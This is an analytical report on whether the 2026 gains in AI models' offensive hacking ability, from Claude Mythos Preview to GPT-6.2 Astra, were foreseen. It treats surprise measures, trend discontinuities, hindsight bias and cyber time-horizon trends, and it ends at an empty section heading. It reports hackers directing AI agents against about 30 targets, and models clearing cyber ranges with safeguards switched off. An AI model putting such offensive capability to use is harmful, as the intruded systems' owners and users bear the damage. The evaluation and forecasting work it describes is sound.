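# Were the 2026 jumps in AI hacking ability expected? Measuring surprise after the fact

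## What happened in 2026, and who called it a surprise

In 2026 AI systems became much better at breaking into computers. These systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can also write code and operate other software. The best known for hacking is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April but declined to release to the public because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's rival OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 in the spring and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. By December two of these models had broken into the hardest practice network yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

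Observers disagreed from the first week about how to describe the jumps. Some said nobody had foreseen them, and others said they continued a trend that security researchers had followed for years. The disagreement matters because if AI forecasters got 2026 badly wrong, their forecasts for 2027 deserve less trust. If they got it right and few people listened, the forecasts were not at fault.

### Flaws, attacks and tests

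A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method for using that flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit are separate skills. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a program that handles its memory carelessly. An attacker must first find the faulty lines of code, then find the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's commands.

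A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

Researchers measure hacking ability with benchmarks, which score every model on the same fixed set of tasks. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 tasks the company ran from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

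Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is bigger, simulating a computer network on which people or models can safely try out a whole attack. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

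### The models in order

- April 2025: Before this month no model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in AISI’s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.
- Late 2025: Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had turned AI agents on roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work, as Axios’ *Behind the Curtain* recounts.
- February 2026: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find unknown flaws in software already in use, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.
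- 24 February 2026: Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff.
- 26 March 2026: Nolan reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable data store.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations, on the terms in Anthropic’s *Project Glasswing* (2026).
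- Spring 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch’s *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber risk, as the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported.
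- Mid-November 2026: OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the same rating, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.
- 1 December 2026: Both Astra models had solved AISI's hardest range, the institute announced in AISI’s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

AISI ran that last test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not measure what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

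### How large the step was

The phrase "step change" first reached the public through the March leak. An Anthropic spokesperson used it to describe the model's general performance to Nolan. In the leaked draft, the company made a stronger claim about hacking, describing the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April Anthropic wrote of "a leap in these cyber skills" on its launch page and "a striking leap in cyber capabilities relative to prior models" in the system card. Six weeks later, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the company's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) applied "step-change" specifically to writing exploits. In all these passages Anthropic compared a new model with older ones, not with what anyone had forecast.

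AISI, which had early access, agreed that hacking ability had risen but was more measured about how much. It called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" (the strongest models of their time) and added that performance had already been improving rapidly. In December, after the Astra results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used stronger language in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

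The best-known dismissal came within days of the April announcement, when Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reported that he was replying to a post by Aisle, an AI security company, so the evidence behind the remark is Aisle's. The company had given small, cheap models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased, and the models recovered much of the same analysis.

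That experiment has a serious limit. Aisle gave the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, whereas an unaided search starts with a whole codebase and no clue where to look. Aisle conceded this in its own report, and a reader quotes the passage in a comment on Newport's essay *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* The same reader points out that a second test in the essay, which Newport credits to the head of Hugging Face, was also Aisle's experiment. Two of the findings that seemed to confirm each other independently therefore probably came from the same experiment.

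Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, also argued from scores. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and Newport called this "solid incremental progress". The share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. How large a step that is depends on how hard the remaining tasks were, which the percentages don't show.

By June more evidence was public, and Epoch AI concluded from it that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure about its improvement at finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners, and a search on that scale would have turned up more flaws with an older model too. The sceptics' strongest evidence came from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already been using several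 AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also explained why some people had found GPT-5.5 just as good. Some comparisons used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved before the model was finished), and others used benchmarks near saturation.

### Whether it left the trend

When ability doubles every few months, a new model can be far better than its predecessor and still be exactly on the existing trend. Much of the disagreement in April came from people confusing a large improvement with a break from the trend.

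Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's gains were "above the previous trend we’ve observed". This claim is about general ability, which Anthropic estimated from hundreds of benchmarks on many subjects, so it isn't evidence about hacking alone. Anthropic also warned that the uncertainty was large because few of those benchmarks were hard enough for the new model.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* made the boldest claim of surprise in the press, opening with the statement that frontier models were gaining cyber capabilities "faster than anyone expected". The claim is based on two estimates by AISI, which put the doubling time of cyber ability at eight months in November 2025 and shortened it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI left open whether they had started a new trend or made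 a single jump. "Anyone" therefore meant one institute extending a line through past results, which is good evidence about the trend but little evidence of what particular people believed.

In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein used the mathematical term "inflection point" to describe the model's consequences, such as the risk to power and water systems and the likely spread of similar models to rivals. Goldstein did not measure the rate of progress before or after April.

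Newport, by contrast, put Mythos in a longer history. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities researchers gave it, while the model before it exploited almost none. Anthropic's security team had already used Opus 4.6 to find over 500 zero-days, two months before the company spoke of thousands. These results show that the skill was developing before Mythos, contrary to what Newport had heard from readers of the alarmed coverage, but they don't show whether it was still growing at its old pace.

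GPT-5.5 added to the evidence that the jumps followed a trend. AISI took its results to mean that recent gains were not limited to a single model family, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) had reported on 7 April that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model. Two companies reaching similar ability at about the same time suggests a general advance more than a chance discovery by one firm, though a general advance can also speed up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected models to keep improving. "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb," The Decoder quoted him as saying.

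### Who had expected what

The claim that the advance surprised people goes back largely to one newspaper column. In the week of the announcement, Friedman (2026) wrote in the New York Times, in *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign*, that the advance had "arrived sooner than expected", but did not say who had expected it later. Friedman also wrote that even Anthropic "reportedly did not anticipate that it would get this good, this fast", and named no source.

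Anthropic's own account only partly fits that. Anthropic wrote that early signs during training had pointed to very strong general capabilities, and that it therefore held a 24-hour safety review, its first of the kind, before opening the model to staff in February. The company had some warning by the winter, but this doesn't show what it had expected a year earlier. The column also describes the hacking skill as a by-product of skill at writing code, which may have made it seem like an accident. But a developer that sees coding scores rise has reason to expect hacking scores to follow.

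The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks to emergency meetings, according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The meetings show that officials thought the news was important, but they are weak evidence of surprise, because Axios had reported before the release that Anthropic was privately warning top officials about the model.

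Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* quotes Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, as saying that a large fraction of his colleagues in the field thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected, and pretty much more of the same". Swire gave no count, and he was speaking after the outcome was known. The article groups Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, with these colleagues, but his quoted words are about damage. He called Mythos "a big deal" and "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world", which he could have believed even if its abilities had astonished him in April.

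One remark predates the event. Goldstein recounts that at the end of 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced AIs were discovering large numbers of zero-days for the first time. Goldstein presents this as a warning that Mythos fulfilled. But Bengio was describing something that had already happened, so his remark supports the people who saw a continuing trend at least as much as those who saw a turning point.

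The plainest admission of surprise came in December from Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, which set the test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," he wrote in a post that Constantin reproduced. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network, and the models got through it the first time it was used. His statement is a first-hand account of a specific expectation, but he did not say how much longer he expected the range to hold or cite an earlier prediction. OpenAI had already warned in August that it could not rule out its coming Astra model reaching "Critical", the level at which a model can, among other things, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help.

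So the people quoted in 2026 were often answering different questions: whether a model was much better than the last one, whether it had departed from the earlier trend, and whether some particular group had expected less. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the other two. Testing the answers requires evidence from before each result, or measurements that cover the period before it. The next sections define the measures, then go through the evidence by type: trends in task length and in combined benchmark scores, tests that models first failed and later passed, written forecasts, expert panels, and markets.

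## How surprise and discontinuity are measured

Surprise is the gap between an outcome and what a named group had predicted on a known earlier date. A discontinuity is a single step in a measured quantity that is much larger than its past rate of progress would produce. Either can occur without the other, because surprise depends on what people expected and discontinuity depends on measurements over time.

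The history of technology has cases of every combination. Those in the table come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarizes a long search for technological jumps by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Grace had measurements of the jumps but no polls of what generals and physicists expected at the time, so the table's columns are less precise than its rows.

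| | People had grounds to expect it | It contradicted what people believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large jump | First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Superconductor working above 90 kelvin, 1987 |
| No large jump | Ratings of chess programs, 1984–2018 | First ceramic superconductor, 1986 |

The Soviet missile of 1957 raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of earlier progress. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so even the shortest crossing requires it to start at roughly 7,000 knots. The previous record, set by an aircraft in 1945, was 288 knots. Rocket speeds were climbing faster than aircraft speeds, and Grace argues that anyone following both could have forecast a jump when rockets gained the range to cross, though that doesn't show that anyone did.

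Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A ceramic discovered in 1986 superconducted below around 30 kelvin, which was not far above the trend in record temperatures. The discovery was astonishing mostly because of the theory and the unusual material. The big jump came a year later, when a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin. Physicists who had read the 1986 result had good reason to expect higher temperatures, so how surprising the second discovery was depends on whether it is compared with a forecast from 1985 or from early 1987.

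The bottom-right cell of the table matters most for the 2026 debate, because someone who last looked at AI hacking ability two years ago can be surprised by a model that is exactly on trend.

### Measuring surprise

A hypothetical forecaster predicts in January that the best model in June will score 60 on some benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the forecast follows a bell-shaped distribution, it gives about two chances in three of a score between 55 and 65. In June the best model scores 75, which is three standard deviations above the forecast and at about the 99.9th percentile of the forecaster's distribution. The forecast gave a score of 75 or higher about one chance in 740.

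A second forecaster also wrote 60, but with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 75 is at the 84th percentile of this forecast, which is unremarkable. Both forecasters missed by 15 points, but only the first should be surprised. The measure's weakness is that a forecaster can be vague to avoid ever being surprised.

A single outcome at the 95th percentile of a forecast doesn't discredit the forecaster, since one outcome in twenty should land that high. If four out of five outcomes do, the forecasts are too low.

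For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, and surprise is measured in bits. An event given a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. An event given 5% carries 4.3 bits, and one given 1% carries 6.6. An event given 100% carries none, while one given 0% carries an infinite amount, which is a good reason to avoid forecasts of 0%.

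Surprisal can mislead when applied to a quantity, such as a score. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible scores into twenty bands and gives each a 5% chance. Any result then has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, even though the forecaster had no strong expectation that it could contradict. The percentile where the score falls in the forecast is a better guide. Surprisal works best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model will complete a particular cyber range by a particular date.

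### Measuring distance from a trend

No forecaster is needed to measure a discontinuity. An analyst fits a line to the earlier results, extends it to the date of the new model, and compares:

months ahead of trend = (new score − score on the line at that date) ÷ (points the line gains per month)

Some quantities grow by doubling, as the length of the tasks that models can complete has done. Their trend line is straight only on a logarithmic scale, and the formula becomes the doubling time multiplied by log₂(actual value / predicted value). A model at twice the predicted level is therefore one doubling time ahead, which would be eight months by AISI's November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate.

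AI Impacts applied a similar formula to technologies going back thousands of years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology whose last data point, five years ago, was 600 units. Progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. The formula above gives the same answer, since the trend would have reached 610 by now and the remaining 190 units equal 95 years of progress. Because the method subtracts the time that has passed, catching up to the trend doesn't count as a jump. If a century without progress ends in one step that delivers exactly the progress expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero.

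The result depends heavily on which curve the analyst extends. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and Grace puts the Great Eastern only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. To limit the freedom to choose a curve, the AI Impacts researchers assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly followed some other shape, and did not look for a better fit.

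The choice of quantity matters as much. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures still standing. The first figure is so large because the all-time height record had hardly moved since the pyramids, and the calculation divides the tower's height advantage by that rate of progress, which was close to zero. A very large number of months ahead can therefore mean that the new result was outstanding or that the old trend was almost flat.

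### How rare large jumps have been

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) classed a step worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress as a moderate discontinuity and a step worth 100 years or more as a large one. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend. Even a large departure from a line through three scattered points would not count as robust.

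The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve contained at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all the large robust jumps, among them nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps.

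Several famous advances did not qualify as discontinuities. The researchers looked for a ten-year discontinuity in US syphilis deaths due to penicillin and found none. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest's earlier results, which covered just two years.

The AI Impacts thresholds are too large for the cyber results of 2026. If an ability doubles every five months, ten years of progress is 24 doublings, a factor of nearly 17 million. No existing cyber benchmark could measure a jump that large, so it would be true but almost uninformative to say that no AI model has produced a ten-year discontinuity. Researchers can still use the method if they measure discontinuities in months instead of years and choose thresholds that suit the trend.

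The group also found that fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, a change of rate coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A jump is also hard to distinguish from a new rate of progress when it happens. The AI Impacts researchers started a new, steeper trend only after two unusually high points in a row. AISI faced the same difficulty with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026.

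### An invented example

Suppose an index of hacking ability rises by 1 point a month, and individual models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 3 points. A new model that scores 7 points above the line is 7 months ahead of trend and 2.3 standard deviations above it.

The number of months ahead measures how much less time people have to prepare than the trend suggested. The number of standard deviations shows whether the result could be ordinary scatter around the trend. If the trend line rose by 2 points a month, the same model would be only 3.5 months ahead but still 2.3 standard deviations above the line.

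If the scatter around the line is bell-shaped, the chance that one particular model lands at least that far above it is about 1%. This figure applies, and suggests a break in the trend, only if the analyst chose the model before seeing its score. If the index covers 15 models and people are discussing this one because it stands out, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the 15 lands that far above the line. That chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, even if the trend has not changed.

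Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect as choosing among models. An analyst who checks a new model against ten benchmarks and reports the one with the largest gap has had ten chances to find a large gap by luck. A combined index, such as Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, removes some of that choice.

The 1% figure also holds only if the analyst knows the line exactly. Suppose the line is fitted to 15 earlier models, released one a month, and the new model is the sixteenth. The slope is then uncertain, and the effect of that uncertainty grows as the line extends beyond the data. Allowing for this raises the chance for a single model from about 1% to about 3%.

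The analyst must also leave the new model out of the fit. Including it raises the line near that model and makes the line steeper. In this example, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.4, and the lead falls from 7 months to less than 5. Anyone who redraws the trend after every release will find each new model closer to the trend than it first seemed.

### Why remembered expectations are weak evidence

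Most statements about surprise in 2026 came from people who already knew the result. Psychologists have studied the effect of such knowledge on judgment since 1975, when Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so for most of them the sentence was false. Across all the events, people who were told an outcome rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than people who were not. The average estimate for a British victory was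 33.8% without the added sentence and 57.2% with it, which lowers the surprisal from 1.6 bits to 0.8.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than the uninformed group had. In the third, people guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This task closely resembles what Peter Swire did in April 2026, when he described how his colleagues in cybersecurity had seen the matter.

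Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers thought this highly relevant if they believed the British had won, but not if they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, GPT-4's success with known vulnerabilities looks like an obvious warning now, although in 2024 it was one result among many, some of which pointed to slower progress.

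Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results, so the size of the bias in this kind of experiment is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When all the comparisons were pooled, the effect was only 0.12.

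But those replications tested whether people can set aside an outcome they have just learned. Evidence about how people remember their own forecasts is more direct. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to give probabilities for possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall those probabilities. After two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, as did 84% of those asked after three to six months. On the line the researchers fitted to the answers, an event originally given 50% was remembered as a little over 70%. For events that had not happened, the distortion was weaker and could have been due to chance.

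Later studies also found this kind of bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it both in people's memories of their own estimates and in comparisons between separate groups. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted 0.36 standard deviations towards their actual performance.

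*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), distinguishes three beliefs that people often confuse: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". Only the first is about a forecast, and anyone can check it against a written record. The second is about the world, and the third is about the speaker's own insight. Swire's colleagues reportedly had expected Mythos, but they could have meant any of the three.

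These beliefs can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after they learned it, yet they remembered their expectations as closer to it than they had been. So a person can feel surprised by an outcome and still misremember what they predicted.

People usually remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were, so a later claim to have expected something should be trusted less than a later admission of surprise. Henry de Zoete's statement that AISI had expected its hardest range to last much longer goes against this bias, and it doesn't flatter the institute. A company that calls its own product astonishing deserves less trust, because it has something to sell.

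*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help. A CIA chapter on intelligence analysis (1999) suggests trying this by asking whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable. If Mythos Preview had scored no better than Opus 4.6, many commentators would probably have explained that progress was bound to slow down. Anyone who finds that explanation as easy to believe as the ones given for the actual result did not have a firm expectation in March.

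### What a usable forecast needs

The memory experiments were hard to repeat on intelligence analysts, according to the CIA chapter, because checking an estimate requires a number and an outcome that nobody can dispute, and CIA estimates seldom had both. Forecasts about AI often lack one or both too. To count as evidence of what people expected in 2026, a forecast should meet six conditions.

- It has a date before the outcome, and a record from that date still exists. Otherwise it is a memory.
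- It names a specific event or quantity. "AI will get much better at hacking" is equally true of a model on the trend and a model far above it.
- Someone who dislikes the answer would still have to agree on whether the event happened. For a benchmark, this means fixing the version, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write) and whether unreleased models count.
- It comes from a defined group. "Nobody expected this" needs a list of the people who were asked.
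- It states a spread, or a probability for a yes-or-no event. Without one there is no percentile and no surprisal, only the size of the miss.
- Whoever cites it chose it for a reason other than its having turned out right, or wrong.

None of the remarks in the previous section meets all six. OpenAI's warning of August 2026 comes closest, because it was public before the model's release and concerned a level the company had defined. But OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule the level out, which is compatible with a probability of either 2% or 90%.

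The condition about spread is easy to misread when the forecast comes from a panel. If half the members name dates between 2027 and 2029, that range shows how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. A member whose best guess is 2028 may still give 2026 a 15% chance. To calculate a surprisal, the organisers have to ask each member for probabilities.

Selection is the hardest condition to meet, because people usually break it without noticing. If 100 people each guess the month in which a model will first complete some test, and each has a 3% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one is right is about 95%. After the event, journalists will find that person and treat the guess as foresight. Someone who wants to show that experts failed to see the event coming can just as easily pick the worst guess. Using every forecast that a platform or panel collected on the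 question avoids this problem, as does choosing forecasters by their record on earlier questions.

### Judging a forecast by what people knew on its date

A forecast can turn out wrong and still have been the best one available. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who missed a tumour on an early X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The patient's current doctors should use the later X-ray, but it is no help in judging the first doctor, who did not have it.

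For AI forecasts, this means separating accuracy from judgment. Surprise measures accuracy, which compares the forecast with the outcome. Assessing the forecaster's judgment means comparing the forecast with the evidence that existed when it was made. Someone who predicted hacking ability in November 2025 from AISI's doubling time of eight months used the institute's current estimate, which AISI did not revise until the following February. If the prediction was too low, it was inaccurate, and the people who relied on it really were surprised. But a critic who uses the February figure to fault the forecaster's judgment makes the second doctor's mistake of relying on evidence that wasn't available at the time.

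To decide whether Mythos Preview broke the trend, an analyst should also use the trend line available before April 2026, which excludes Mythos Preview and any older results published later. A curve fitted in December to the whole year's results may describe 2026 very well, but forecasters could not have used it in March.

Judging a forecast requires knowing what information the forecaster had as well as the date, because people knew different things on the same day. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. If one of them had predicted in March that the next model would be far better at writing exploits, that would have been closer to a leak than a forecast, and it would not show what outsiders could have predicted.

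## Trends in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete

AISI's doubling times of eight months and 4.7 months are for the time horizon of the best models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure for software engineering in March 2025, and other researchers soon applied it to hacking. At least two trend lines for hacking were public before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone can extend them to April 2026 and compare the result with the model's performance.

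### How researchers estimate a time horizon

To measure the length of tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on each task, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates.

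The model then attempts each task several times (six, in METR's case), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% it is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

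If a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with task lengths in minutes, its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. A later model with the same β and an α of 4.8 has horizons of 256 and about 52 minutes. Both have doubled, which is why the 50% and 80% horizons tend to grow at the same rate even though the 50% horizon is much longer. AISI's estimated doubling time of eight months applied to both.

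Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, whose steepness gives the doubling time. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to data from models released from 2019 to early 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon is based on an average success rate, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower than 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

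### The trend lines for hacking

In mid-2025 Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking in a self-funded project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). Peters found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months and was six minutes for the best models. The 552 tasks came from five collections and ranged from terminal commands that take a second to a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours.

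Only 40 of those tasks had human times from competitions. Peters used these times as a guide to estimate most of the others, with help from an AI model. The competition times came from some of the world's best teams, whose members could work in parallel. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could be a significant reason why the six-minute horizon was only a tenth of METR's figure for software. Each model also had only one attempt at each task.

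Another weakness of the five-month figure is that it depends heavily on the shape of the curve at task lengths where there are no data. Peters's trend starts with GPT-2, from 2019. A line that reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the collection.

In November 2025, Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, set out to fix the study's faults. They planned repeated attempts, more varied tasks and time estimates from a security professional. Peters already described progress since June as "remarkable". Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia, and to a study with ten security professionals.

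Lyptus used 291 tasks and, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at about 30 seconds, roughly a thousand times what Peters's line gives. That difference helps explain why the two studies found such different rates from the same starting year. It also means that Peters's doubling time of five months may be close to Lyptus's 5.7 partly by coincidence.

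The best models in the Lyptus study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, came out in February 2026 and had horizons of about three hours. They were above both of the study's trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. Hacking ability was therefore already above a fitted exponential trend before Mythos Preview.

AISI published its eight-month estimate in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates to 18 December. The 50% horizon had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, based on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. For its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, AISI looked only at models since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI's *How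 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI had timed experts on over a third of its tasks by the time it published that figure.

### Comparison with software

METR's series mainly covers software engineering, although some tasks involve cybersecurity. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on models since late 2024.

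| | Longer period | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | 9.8 months (since 2019) | 5.7 months (since 2024) |
| AISI, hacking | 8 months (since 2023) | 4.7 months (since late 2024) |
| METR, software | 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 4.2 months (since late 2024) |

In each row the recent doubling time is about 60% of the longer-run one. The rows aren't independent, because the three groups tested many of the same models, but they suggest that AISI's revision was due only partly to new results. Some of it probably came from leaving out the slower years before late 2024.

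Mythos Preview hardly changed the software trend. When AISI included the model, METR's doubling time fell from 4.2 months to 4.0. But METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added this warning on the day it published its result for an early version of Mythos Preview.

METR updated its series on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

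That is close to a projection of the earlier software trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra seven months after Opus 4.6 came out, and a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 4.2 months would reach about 38 hours in that time. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Still, software ability seems to have stayed near its recent trend during a year when AISI's hacking results departed from theirs.

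### Extending the lines to April 2026

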